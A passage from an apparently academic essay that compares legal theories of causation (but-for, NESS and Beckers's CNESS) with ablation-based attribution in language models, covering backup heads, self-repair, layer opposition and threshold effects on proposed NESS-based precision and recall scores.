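Removing $A_1$ turns on $B$, and the output stays at 1. The but-for effect of $A_1$ is therefore $v(\{A_1, A_2\}) - v(\{A_2\}) = 0$, although $A_1$ alone caused the output. The effect of $A_2$ is also 0, which is correct because $A_2$ did not cause the output. Yet an explanation that names only $A_2$ gets a perfect sufficiency score, because $A_2$ can produce the output when $A_1$ is removed. By that reasoning, a court would convict the person who set the late fire because that fire could have burned the house down.

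McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish two effects that come apart here. The total effect of changing a component is the change in the output when everything downstream recomputes. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps the value it had in the original run. Measured as falls in the output,

$$\text{total effect of } A_1 = Y - Y(A_1 \text{ off}) = 1 - 1 = 0,$$

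$$\text{direct effect of } A_1 = Y - Y(A_1 \text{ off},\ B \text{ held at } 0) = 1 - 0 = 1.$$

For $A_2$ both effects are 0. The direct effect therefore identifies $A_1$ as the cause and not $A_2$, as a court would. Measuring it requires a run that the network would never produce on its own, in which $A_1$ is off, $A_2$ is on and the backup fails to respond. Formal definitions of an actual cause specify when a tester may hold a variable in place like this.

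The direct effect can't replace the total effect in general, because a component that works entirely through later components has no direct effect, however much the output depends on it. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers of a language model had large total effects and almost no direct ones. In a deep network, the tester should therefore hold only the backup fixed and let the other components recompute, which requires knowing where the backup is.

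Mueller classes backups in language models as preemption and remarks that simple ablation would discover $A_1$, but would not discover $A_2$ unless the researcher had first ablated $A_1$. In the toy model it discovers neither. Mueller's remark is right only if the backup compensates partially. Suppose that the backup restores a share $r$ of what $A_1$ contributed, so that $Y = A_1 + rB$. Removing $A_1$ then lowers the output by

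$$1 - r,$$

and removing $A_2$ still does nothing. If $r$ is 0.7, the researcher finds $A_1$ but measures less than a third of its contribution. If $r$ is 1, the researcher has nothing to find. This also limits Mueller's advice to remove the components already discovered and see which others then start to matter. It's good advice, but a perfect backup hides the component that the search would have to start from.

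### Why removal can't separate a backup from a second cause

The outputs in the table above are exactly those of the model in which either component was enough, which represented the merged fires. Write $v_{\text{backup}}$ and $v_{\text{either}}$ for the two sets of outputs. For every set $S$ of components kept,

$$v_{\text{backup}}(S) = v_{\text{either}}(S).$$

A score that uses only the results of removals is some function $g$ of the explanation $e$ and the outputs $v$. It follows that

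$$g(e, v_{\text{backup}}) = g(e, v_{\text{either}}) \quad \text{for every explanation } e.$$

The same explanation therefore scores best for both models. But under the law, only $A_1$ is a cause in the backup model, while both components are causes in the other, so no such score can identify the legally correct explanation in both.

The argument applies to comprehensiveness, sufficiency, deletion, insertion, Shapley values and Wang and colleagues' three circuit scores, provided that ablation means switching a component off. It also applies to noising and denoising. In the toy model, a backup responds to denoising but not to noising, as an OR gate does, so some of the OR gates that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small could be backups.

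Allowing the tester to remove $B$ doesn't help. We can give the merged-fires model a matching component by writing

$$Y = A_1 \text{ or } B, \qquad B = A_2.$$

The tester can now keep any of eight sets of components, and the two models give the same output for each. In both, the output is on exactly when the tester keeps $A_1$, or keeps both $A_2$ and $B$. Removing $B$ sets it to 0, so the tester can't tell from the result whether $B$ was already 0.

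In practice the scores tend to favour naming both $A_1$ and $A_2$, which is the answer for merged fires. An explanation of the backup model that names only $A_1$ gets 0 for comprehensiveness, and adding $A_2$ raises the score to a perfect 1. Wang and colleagues' minimality test doesn't reject $A_2$, because $A_2$ matters once the tester has removed $A_1$, and their completeness test requires it. Yet $A_2$ did nothing to produce this output, though an engineer who plans to alter the model may want to know about it.

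What distinguishes the models is the value of $B$ in the original run.

| Measurement | Backup | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| Value of $B$ in the original run | 0 | 1 |
| Fall when $A_1$ is off and $B$ recomputes | 0 | 0 |
| Fall when $A_1$ is off and $B$ keeps its original value | 1 | 0 |

Holding $B$ in place doesn't always work, since it identifies neither cause in the merged-fires model. But an auditor who has read $B$ knows which situation applies and can choose a suitable test.

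In philosophers' usual example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) gives the standard equations. The bottle shatters if either rock hits it, Suzy's rock hits if she throws, and Billy's hits if he throws and hers doesn't hit. These equations match the toy backup, with Billy's hit as $B$. To tell this case from one in which both rocks hit at the same time, we need to know whether Billy's rock hit, as well as who threw and whether the bottle broke.

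A backup cause may also never start. In another of Beckers' examples, a trainee assassin shoots the victim while a supervisor stands by to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The supervisor never fires, whereas Billy had already thrown his rock, but the same kind of evidence is missing in both cases. Here we have to find out whether the supervisor fired.

Sometimes an auditor can't look inside the model, for instance because a company allows access only to its inputs and outputs. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) argues that we should regard a possible cause as preempted only if we have independent evidence that it was. In Dyrkolbotn's example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. Dyrkolbotn counts Jane as contributing to Bob's death, since nothing suggests that Julie's dose stopped Jane's from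 working. On this principle, an auditor with only removal results should name both $A_1$ and $A_2$. That seems a reasonable default when $B$ is hidden, but an auditor who can read $B$ should do so.

The philosopher Ned Hall objected in 2007 that even the complete equations may not settle what caused what, because situations with matching equations can call for different judgments about cause. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but nobody poisons it. The drinker survives if there is an antidote or no poison. Both conditions hold, so this case has the same form as the merged fires, but few people would say the antidote caused the drinker to survive.

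Halpern's *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) answers such problems by adding information about what normally happens. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) suggests that the same addition should work for other definitions based on equations. It is much harder to see what to add for a neural network, because a neuron has at most a typical value, not a normal one in the sense that unpoisoned coffee is normal. If two networks have matching equations for every component, they do the same computation, so any difference in our verdicts must come from what we take the values to represent. Hall's objection therefore suggests that some disagreements will remain after the auditor has read everything, but it doesn't weaken the case for reading $B$.

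### Backups in language models

Wang and colleagues came across backups in 2022 while studying how GPT-2 small completes the sentence in which John hands a drink to Mary. Three attention heads, which they called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When the researchers disabled these heads, other heads that do not normally copy the name, which they called backup name movers, began to do so. The structure a researcher finds in the network therefore depends on what the researcher has already removed.

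They suspected that dropout during training was the cause. A year later, McGrath and colleagues ruled that out as a general explanation by finding the same behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They named the behaviour the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

Their experiment covered 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a player is known for. They ablated one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with values from 15 other prompts, then measured how much each later layer directly raised or lowered the raw score of the model's preferred word. They expected a layer's total effect to be at least as large as its direct effect, because removing the layer should also disrupt whatever depends on it. In most layers and for most prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect.

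A later attention layer often increased its support for the word, and late layers that normally suppress the preferred word suppressed it less. This compensation was strongest for layers in the middle of the network, where it made up about 70% of the loss. Measuring those layers by ablation would therefore have captured less than a third of their direct contribution.

McGrath and colleagues wondered whether responsibility for the output belongs to the layer that acts in the intact network or to the parts that compensate after its removal. If the compensating parts were idle before the removal, the layer that acted is clearly the legal cause, as the early fire was.

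Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked beyond such narrow tasks. They ablated individual heads in several families of models, using ordinary text of the sort the models had learned from, and defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the raw score of the correct word, and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Many heads in later layers showed repair, though it was usually incomplete and varied a lot from one word to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so the model did better without the head.

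Rushing and Nanda found it somewhat reassuring that repair is incomplete. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate may not change which ones a researcher includes in a circuit. This reasoning applies to finding the main components and covers Mueller's partial case, but it doesn't apply to components near the cutoff or to cases where repair is complete.

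Rushing and Nanda also proposed an explanation for backups that closely resembles the late fire. Several heads may be able to do the same task. The earliest head that detects the need for the task does it, and may leave a signal that the task is done, so the later heads stay inactive. If a researcher removes the earliest head, the task is still undone, so a later head does it. Rushing and Nanda call this explanation speculative and give evidence against it. For example, heads that do very basic tasks, such as looking up the previous word, don't seem to have backups.

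*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the handover in GPT-2 small more closely. Removing the three name movers reduced the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the name movers but froze the backups at their original outputs, the preference fell by a further 0.57. Freezing the backups corresponds to holding $B$ in place in the toy experiment.

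The figures also show that these backups were already adding 0.57, about a third of what they later contributed, before anyone removed anything. They are more like a small fire already burning at the edge of the house than a fire that came too late. The small fire would have spread if the larger one had not already consumed most of the fuel. An explanation of the original output should probably mention the backups as minor contributors.

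Gong and colleagues built a search method on this behaviour. It measures the effect of removing each head, first with the name movers present and then with them gone, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. A known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that left the name movers in place. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. So the search detects backups for the name movers in particular, not just signs of a damaged network.

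The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied circuit. The ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. And because the method compares the results of removals, it can't show whether a component was idle. In the toy models, the effect of $A_2$ grows from 0 to 1 whether $A_2$ was a backup or a full partner. For GPT-2 small, that information came from the separate measurement of what the backups contributed before the removal.

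Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, trace the low scores of backup heads to an interaction between each head and the rest of the network. They measure this interaction as the head's noising effect minus its denoising effect, which is −1 for both the backup model and the merged fires. A negative interaction is therefore a useful sign that noising has understated a component's importance, but it can't be used to distinguish the backup model from the merged fires.

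The size of the problem depends on the prompts. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues made the corrupted prompt for the Mary and John task by swapping the two names, noising and denoising ranked the heads in GPT-2 small similarly, with a correlation of 0.92. With three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.51. In the larger GPT-2 medium it was as low as 0.15, so the two rankings were almost unrelated.

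### Does the network repair itself, or does the test create the repair?

Removing a component may set off changes that have nothing to do with a backup. Before a language model computes its scores, it rescales its internal state to a standard size. Removing a head often shrinks the state, so the rescaling enlarges whatever is left, including the support that other components were already giving to the same word. If $S$ is the size before the removal and $S'$ the size after it, Rushing and Nanda show that when nothing else responds,

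$$\Delta\text{score} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

Suppose the word's score was 15, the removed head directly contributed 0.5, and the state shrinks by about 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The score changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. More than half of the head's contribution seems to have been repaired, although no other component did anything differently. The apparent repair is a side effect of how the tester removed the head, so this case has no equivalent of the second fire that a court would consider.

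The side effect is common. Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in the small model Pythia-160M and found that the state shrank on 91% of the words they examined when the replacement was the head's output on unrelated text, and on all of them when it was zero. They estimated that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but cautioned that this figure is only a rough indication. They also suggested that many apparent repairs could be uninteresting results of pushing a network into states it never normally enters.

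Later experiments suggest that rescaling plays a minor part in the best-known cases. When Gong and colleagues repeated their search with the scale fixed at its original value, the GPT-2 backups kept about 80% of their increase, and the search separated them from other heads better than before. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) put the share due to rescaling at no more than 4.5% in the components they checked. Fixing the scale is easy, but these results show that it won't eliminate compensation. They don't show that the 30% estimate was wrong, because the percentages measure different things in different models.

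A more serious doubt is whether the compensating components are backups at all. Rushing and Nanda describe an early component that adds $x$ to a word's score and a later one that responds by subtracting $0.7x$. If a researcher removes the early component, the later one has nothing to oppose, and the score falls by only $0.3x$. This looks like a backup that restores 70%. We can compare the two by letting $A_1$ contribute 1 and giving $B$ different equations:

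$$\text{backup: } B = 0.7\,(1 - A_1), \qquad \text{opposition: } B = -0.7\,A_1, \qquad Y = A_1 + B.$$

| Measurement | Backup | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
| $B$ in the original run | 0 | −0.7 |
| Original output | 1 | 0.3 |
| Output after removing $A_1$ | 0.7 | 0 |
| Fall when $B$ recomputes | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Fall when $B$ keeps its original value | 1 | 1 |

The total and direct effects are the same in both columns, but their interpretation differs. With a backup, $A_1$ produced the whole output of 1, so the fall of 0.3 when it is removed greatly understates its role. With an opponent, the output was only 0.3, and removing $A_1$ eliminates all of it. In that case the removal test fairly measures $A_1$'s overall effect, and an explanation that left out $B$ would miss a component that strongly opposed $A_1$.

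Opposition seems to be widespread. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions of these additions on about 100,000 words and word fragments. In five of seven model families, adjacent layers partly cancelled each other in ordinary runs, with no ablation. The average similarity was about −0.2, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. When the researchers changed how strongly one layer contributed, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion.

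Removing a layer's contribution in such a model also removes the correction that opposed it, so some of the apparent repair must come from losing that correction. But Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-2, the family in which Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads, so this can't explain the apparent repair there.

Ahmad and colleagues make the strongest case that self-repair is not a response to damage. They gave four language models true and false statements to judge. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Instead of simply deleting these neurons' signal, the researchers turned it down in steps, from its normal value through a neutral midpoint to the value it would have had for the opposite statement. At each step they measured the contribution of other components. A component that switches on after a failure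 should stay flat at first and then rise. One that is always coupled to the signal should change in a straight line:

$$\text{contribution} = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, from 1 (normal) to −1 (reversed), and $\gamma$ is the coupling.

They found that the components' contributions changed linearly with the signal's strength. Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a coupling reliably different from zero. For 52 of these the coupling was negative, so they contributed more as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two others, typically to within 9% of a component's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach followed the same rule, all with negative couplings. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that deletion releases a coupling that was already active.

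This is good evidence against a component that switches on only after a failure, as the toy backup does, but it doesn't show that every compensating component is an opponent. In the last table, $B$ falls by 0.7 in both columns as $A_1$ goes from off to on, so the slopes are identical and only the starting level differs. The neurons that Ahmad and colleagues feature from their four main models contributed negatively in the normal run, so they were opponents. Gong and colleagues' figure for the GPT-2 backups, on a different measure, was positive, so as a group those heads were helping a little and could help more.

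Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task in their four main models and chose components whose connection to words such as "true" and "false" was easy to read, so the proportion of opponents could be very different elsewhere. An auditor who sees compensation in another model would have to measure what the compensating component was contributing before the ablation, because the auditor can't infer this from either the total or the direct effect of the removed component.

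## Does the NESS test repair the scores?

Removal tests go wrong on both merged and successive fires because they count something as a cause only if the effect could not have happened without it. For C to be a cause of E, the NESS test requires only that C was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for E. C can therefore be a cause even if E would have happened without it.

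### Where the test came from

A dropped match starts a fire only if there is also oxygen and something dry to burn. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, trace the idea behind NESS to Arthur Schopenhauer and John Stuart Mill, who both held that the full cause of an event is the whole set of such conditions. We call the match "the cause" because it is the condition that interests us, though the oxygen contributed no less. Mill also assumed that only one sufficient set would be complete in any situation, which rules out cases like merged fires, where more than one set is complete.

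Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré applied the idea to particular legal cases in their 1959 book *Causation in the Law*. In 1965 the philosopher John Mackie called a similar condition INUS, for an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. His example was a short circuit that burns down a house. The short circuit is insufficient because the fire also needs something flammable nearby. The whole set of conditions is unnecessary because houses can burn down in other ways.

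In 1985, Richard Wright developed Hart and Honoré's version of the test for particular events and called it NESS. Mackie often gets the credit for the legal test, but Wright and Puppe point out that he used INUS only to describe causal laws. He kept the but-for test for particular events, so he accepted that two merged fires together caused the damage even though neither fire was a cause of it.

### Trying it on the fires

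In the toy model of merged fires, the output $Y$ is on if either $A_1$ or $A_2$ is on. Both are on. The set containing only $A_1$ is sufficient for $Y$. Removing $A_1$ leaves the empty set, which is not sufficient, so $A_1$ passes the NESS test. $A_2$ passes for the same reason.

The test also handles cases where the other methods failed. When the railroad's fire needed dry brush to reach the house, noising and denoising one component at a time missed both the fire and the brush. Together they form a sufficient set in which each is necessary, so both pass. When 20 people push a bus over a cliff and 14 would have been enough, each person belongs to some group of 14 in which every member was necessary, so all 20 pass. Section 27 of the Third Restatement doesn't cover the bus case. Wright and Puppe complain that the section fails to state the NESS test properly, although the official comments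 on it do.

A fire can destroy a house only if the house is still standing when the fire arrives. When two fires arrive in succession, only the early one meets this condition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore explains that the late fire fails the NESS test because its set of conditions doesn't include a standing house.

The same reasoning applies to the toy backup. $B = 1$ would be sufficient for the output, but NESS counts only conditions that actually held, and $B$ was 0 in the original run. Removal results don't include $B$'s original value.

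### What makes a set sufficient?

This answer depends on including "a house still standing" in the late fire's set, and the test as stated doesn't require that. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern objects that NESS has no definition of "sufficient". In an example he takes from Wright, Paula poisons Victoria's tea, Victoria drinks it, and Sharon shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking together look sufficient for Victoria's death, and the drinking alone does not, so under NESS Paula seems to have caused a death that she only attempted to cause.

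Wright said that the poison was a cause only if Victoria was still alive when it took effect. Halpern doesn't see how this condition helps. Victoria ends up dead whether the poison killed her or she was already dead when it took effect, so adding the condition doesn't make the set any more sufficient for her death. It is also unclear where to stop adding conditions, since some people might be immune to the poison, or an antidote might work within five minutes.

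Fumerton and Kress (2001) make the same objection in *Causation and the Law* with an example of two bridges. One collapses into a river and stops a ship from reaching port. A second bridge, further along the ship's route, has also collapsed. Wright thought the second bridge didn't cause the delay, because the ship never got that far. But the ship was on the wrong side of it and had no other way through. Those facts and the laws of nature together imply that the ship could not arrive on time.

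Fumerton and Kress call this lawful sufficiency and distinguish it from causal sufficiency. If the sun is at 45 degrees and a flagpole's shadow is a certain length, we can work out the pole's height from the laws of nature. The shadow is lawfully sufficient for the height but doesn't cause it.

Wright (2011) replied in *The NESS Account of Natural Causation* that he meant causal sufficiency. In the passages that Beckers quotes, Wright describes a causal law as an "if–then" statement that runs only from cause to effect. A set is sufficient only if it supplies every condition in the "if" part. Wright and Puppe illustrate this with a victim who swallows a lethal poison and is then killed with an axe. The poison guaranteed that she would be dead within hours, but she bled to death before the process described by the law of death by poisoning was completed.

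Fumerton and Kress anticipated this answer. They say that a test for causation that relies on causal laws is "nearly tantamount to defining causation as causation."

The criticism seems right about NESS as a definition, because someone who didn't know what causation was could not learn it from Wright's reply. NESS is more useful as a practical test than the criticism suggests, because a pathologist can find out whether a poison had begun to stop the victim's heart. But that knowledge comes from the pathologist, not from NESS, so if nobody knows how a chemical produces a cancer, a court can't use NESS to work it out.

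### Why a network is an easier case

An auditor with full access to a network has the knowledge that the court lacks, because each neuron's equation specifies which earlier values it depends on and how. The direction of causation is always clear because the network computes later layers from earlier ones, so the puzzle of the flagpole and its shadow doesn't arise.

Beckers argues that such equations serve the same purpose as Wright's causal laws. He quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who describes an equation as a law specifying the value nature would give a variable for every combination of values of the variables it depends on. According to Beckers, Wright is sceptical of accounts of causation built on equations. The philosophical circularity also remains, since these equations are themselves causal claims. But an auditor only has to find out which components produced an output,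 not explain what causation is.

Fumerton and Kress raise a further problem, which mostly doesn't arise for networks. Suppose someone plants a bomb that a radioactive atom will set off at random, in five minutes or perhaps in two thousand years. If it goes off, planting it was surely a cause of the damage. Yet no set of earlier conditions was sufficient for the explosion, so planting the bomb fails the NESS test. A language model's next word is often picked at random too, but the model calculates the probabilities by fixed arithmetic. An auditor can treat the word's probability as the effect, or record the random number and treat it as another input.

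Knowing the model's equations helps less when an explanation uses larger units. The equations describe neurons and attention heads, but an explanation may refer to "the part that detects repeated names". A researcher has to discover what that part consists of and how it affects the rest of the model, and can get this wrong just as a court can get the chemistry of a poison wrong.

### Stapleton's and Moore's objections

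Some lawyers would reject NESS even if every causal law were written out. Jane Stapleton, whose bus example the UK Supreme Court borrowed, thinks lawyers are right to ignore philosophical inquiries into causation. Wright and Puppe's replies to her suggest two more specific complaints. One is that Wright doesn't explain how an absence, such as a failure to act, can cause anything. The other is that laws of nature don't cover results that depend on human rules, such as the outcome of a vote.

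Human rules cause little trouble in an audit. If a bank refuses everyone who scores below 600, the auditor can write that rule as one more equation.

Absences are harder for the NESS test to handle. When both detectors in the safety filter fail to fire, NESS counts both failures as causes, whereas courts usually hold neither person liable in comparable cases. Fumerton and Kress think that most published criticisms do not undermine the core of Wright's theory, but they see some merit in the legal scholar David Fischer's objections about such double omissions. For the filter, however, NESS still gives the answer an engineer needs.

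In *Moore on Causation and Responsibility*, Wright (2024) describes a deeper objection from Moore, who rejects every theory that treats a particular case of causation as an instance of a general law. Moore holds instead that we simply recognise causation when we see it. Wright responds that Moore relies too much on intuition, especially his own.

Intuition may be a good enough guide to fires, about which nearly everyone agrees. But I doubt anyone has trustworthy intuitions about attention heads, so Moore's alternative gives an auditor very little to work with. Stapleton's 2015 proposal has a similar drawback. As Moore describes it, something is a cause if the harm depended on it or if it made an "actual contribution" to the harm, and he calls this contribution "primitive and mysterious".

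### Beckers's definitions

Beckers turns NESS into a test that a computer could apply. Suppose $\mathbf{X} = \mathbf{x}$ fixes some of the components at particular values. It is sufficient for $E = e$ if the equation for $E$ gives $e$ under every possible setting of the other components. Then $C = c$ is a direct NESS cause of $E = e$ if there is some set of other components, $\mathbf{W} = \mathbf{w}$, such that

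1. $C = c$ and $\mathbf{W} = \mathbf{w}$ both held in the actual run;
2. $C = c$ and $\mathbf{W} = \mathbf{w}$ together are sufficient for $E = e$;
3. $\mathbf{W} = \mathbf{w}$ without $C = c$ is not.

For the trainee assassin and his supervisor, the equations are

$$\text{Victim dies} = \text{Trainee shoots or Supervisor shoots}, \qquad \text{Supervisor shoots} = \text{not Trainee shoots}.$$

If the trainee shoots, the victim dies whatever the supervisor does, so the trainee's shot is sufficient. The empty set isn't sufficient, because the victim would live if neither of them shot. The trainee's shot is therefore a direct NESS cause, with $\mathbf{W}$ empty.

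In the story, it is impossible for neither of them to shoot, but we have to consider that case anyway because of the words "every possible setting". Under Halpern's own definition of sufficiency, we consider only what the equations allow once we have fixed the members of a set, together with any other facts of the actual case. Beckers shows that this goes wrong if the trainee loses his nerve and the supervisor shoots. Since one of them always shoots, the victim's death is guaranteed without any further conditions. The empty set is therefore already sufficient, so the supervisor's shot doesn't count as a cause under Halpern's version.

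Most causes work through intermediate steps, so Beckers also counts $C$ as a NESS cause of $E$ if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from $C$ to $E$. In the merged-fires model with the extra component, $A_2$ directly causes $B$ and $B$ directly causes $Y$, so $A_2$ is a NESS cause of $Y$.

Chains create an awkward result in the assassins example, because shooting and not shooting would both count as causes of the same death. If the trainee had not shot, that would have caused the supervisor to shoot, and her shot would have caused the death. An earlier definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens ruled this out by counting something as a cause only if its alternative would not also have been a NESS cause of the effect. That requirement is too strict, because it means that the trainee's actual shot did not cause the death.

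Beckers's solution, the counterfactual NESS definition or CNESS, compares the paths by which the actual value of $C$ and an alternative value would produce the effect. $C = c$ is a CNESS cause of $E = e$ if it is a NESS cause along some path, and some other value of $C$ would not have been a NESS cause of $E = e$ along that path or any part of it. The trainee's shot killed the victim directly, whereas his failure to shoot would have caused the death only through the supervisor, who is not on the direct path. The shot therefore made a difference to how the victim died, so it is a CNESS cause. In the toy backup, $A_1$ is a CNESS cause for the same reason.

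### The boulder and the hiker

Chaining has another problem, which Mueller explains with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking caused him to survive, so if causes always chain, the boulder caused his survival.

Writing $R$ for the rolling boulder, $D$ for ducking and $L$ for living, we have

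$$D = R, \qquad L = D \text{ or not } R.$$

In the actual case, $R$, $D$ and $L$ are all 1. $R$ is a direct NESS cause of $D$, and $D$ is a direct NESS cause of $L$, so the boulder counts as a cause of the hiker's survival under NESS. It does not count as a cause under CNESS. If there had been no boulder, its absence would have been directly sufficient for the hiker to live, and the direct route counts as part of any longer route.

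Under CNESS, therefore, a cause of a cause is not always a cause of the final effect. The boulder is a CNESS cause of the ducking, and the ducking is a CNESS cause of the survival, but the boulder is not a CNESS cause of the survival.

The table also includes a component that selects which of two parts of a network to use when both would give the same answer. Under NESS, the selector is a cause of the answer because its setting and the chosen part are together sufficient for it. Under CNESS, it isn't a cause, because the other setting would have produced the answer in the same direct way.

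| Candidate cause | But-for | NESS | CNESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either merged fire | No | Yes | Yes |
| Early fire | No | Yes | Yes |
| Late fire | No | No | No |
| Boulder, for the hiker's survival | No | Yes | No |
| Selector between two parts that agree | No | Yes | No |

Mueller argues that neural networks contain many cases like the boulder, where dependence does not carry through from $A$ to $B$ to $C$. One set of conditions he cites for it to carry through is that $A$ can put $B$ into any of its possible states and that every path from $A$ to $C$ goes through $B$. Networks seldom meet these conditions. Many neurons jointly determine the value of $B$, so $A$ can rarely set it alone. And if the layer between $A$ and $C$ has $n$ neurons, there are $n$ paths between them, a number that grows exponentially with the number of layers. Every path does pass through the complete internal state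 at the end of a layer, but that state is too large a unit to explain much.

Mueller describes this version as sufficient but not necessary, so dependence could still carry through the chain in networks that don't meet it. He doesn't measure how often dependence fails to carry through, but he shows that a researcher can't assume a component at the start of a chain affected the output just because each step depends on the one before it.

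His experiment on how Pythia 70M continues numbered lists shows why researchers would still want chains. The model has a succession feature, which promotes the next item in a list, and only the search that measured effects on that feature itself revealed how the model builds it. Besides the number detectors described earlier, that search found a route through punctuation. Features that respond to any comma lead to features for commas inside lists of numbers, which lead to features for comma-separated lists of numbers.

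Chaining the connections would give the comma detectors credit for the model's writing "4". Mueller recommends a more cautious reading, in which each connection describes only the relation between its two ends. On that reading, the evidence supports the claim that a comma detector helped activate the succession feature, but whether it also helped produce the "4" has to be tested separately.

### Turning NESS into a score

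The usual scores reward an explanation that names one set of components that was enough, or one set that the output couldn't do without. A score based on NESS would give credit for every component that belonged to any set that was just enough. One could build it as follows. Call a set of components, held at their actual values, minimal if it is sufficient for the output and no smaller part of it is. Let $U$ contain every component that belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. An explanation that names the components $R$ then gets two numbers:

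$$\text{precision} = \frac{|R \cap U|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|R \cap U|}{|U|}.$$

Precision is the share of the named components that were causes, and recall is the share of the causes that the explanation names.

$U$ contains exactly the direct NESS causes. If $C$ completes a sufficient set, we can remove members of that set until removing any other would make it insufficient. The remaining set must include $C$, because even the larger set was insufficient without $C$.

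In simple models this corrects the mistakes of the earlier scores. An explanation of the merged fires that names only $A_1$ has a perfect sufficiency score but a recall of 1/2. In the model that needs both $A_1$ and $A_2$, an explanation that names $A_1$ and the idle $A_3$ has a perfect comprehensiveness score, but its precision and recall are both 1/2. An explanation that names 14 of the 20 people who pushed the bus satisfies both of ERASER's scores but has a recall of 0.7.

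In the backup model, the tester can wrongly credit $A_2$ by keeping it on, trying both values of $A_1$, and letting the backup $B$ respond. The output stays on each time, so $A_2$ seems sufficient, although it did nothing. This is the mistake about the further bridge, since $A_2$ guaranteed the output without producing it. To avoid it, the tester has to treat $B$ as a component with its own setting, check sufficiency one equation at a time, and work backwards along the chain. A shortcut that uses only the results of removals would fail for the reason proved in the previous section.

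### What breaks in a real network

Real activations vary continuously, so we first have to decide what counts as the same output. If only exactly the same number counts, almost every component with any influence is needed, and $U$ contains nearly the whole network. If any output above some threshold counts, the credit depends on the threshold, sometimes in strange ways.

Suppose three neurons contribute 6, 3 and 1 to a total of 10, and the output is on if the total reaches a threshold. A neuron that we don't hold at its actual value can contribute any amount from 0 upwards.

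| Threshold | Minimal sufficient sets, by contribution | Contributions credited |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | {6} and {3, 1} | 6, 3 and 1 |
| 5 | {6} | 6 |
| 8 | {6, 3} | 6 and 3 |
| 9.5 | {6, 3, 1} | 6, 3 and 1 |

The smallest neuron is a cause at the lowest threshold and at 9.5, but not at 5 or 8. Whenever it gets credit, it gets as much as the neuron that contributes six times more.

The law has a similar difficulty with unequal causes. Moore describes two attackers who stab a victim at the same moment, one fatally and one not. The victim bleeds to death, mostly from the fatal wound. Courts always hold the attacker who inflicted the fatal wound liable, but are inconsistent about the other.

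The result depends on the permitted range of values as much as on the threshold. If each contribution could fall to −10, no set of one or two neurons would be sufficient at any threshold in the table, because the neurons left out could pull the total below it. All three neurons would then be causes at every one of those thresholds. Testing "every possible setting" therefore still requires choosing a baseline, because someone has to decide which settings are possible. The values each component takes on ordinary text are a reasonable choice, but a different sample of text could change the answer.

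Dividing the network differently can also change which components count as causes. At a threshold of 5, the neuron contributing 1 was not a cause. Now suppose that the contribution of 6 comes from six units contributing 1 each, and the contribution of 3 from three such units. Any five of the ten units are sufficient, so all ten are causes, including the neuron that was not a cause before, even though the computation is the same. An explanation in terms of attention heads could therefore leave out a component that an explanation of the same output in terms of neurons would have to include.

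There can also be too many sets to list. Twenty people form 38,760 different groups of 14. If a hundred neurons contribute equally and fifty are needed, there are about $10^{29}$ minimal sufficient sets. Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise. One minimal sufficient set containing a component is enough to show that the component belongs to $U$, so we don't need to list them all. But a search that starts with everything and discards whatever it can will stop at a single minimal set, as ACDC did at Chen and colleagues' OR gate. Failing to find a set that includes a component is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

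Finally, membership in a sufficient set can be trivial. Fumerton and Kress imagine a switchman who fails to pull a switch, so that two trains collide. His failure was part of a sufficient set, but so was the fact that Bill Gates was not watching over him, since Gates might have reminded him to pull it. They don't think this matters much in law, because courts look only at wrongful conduct and then apply the rules on proximate cause. An audit usually does neither. A complete list of a network's NESS causes would likewise include every inactive neuron that could have blocked the output.

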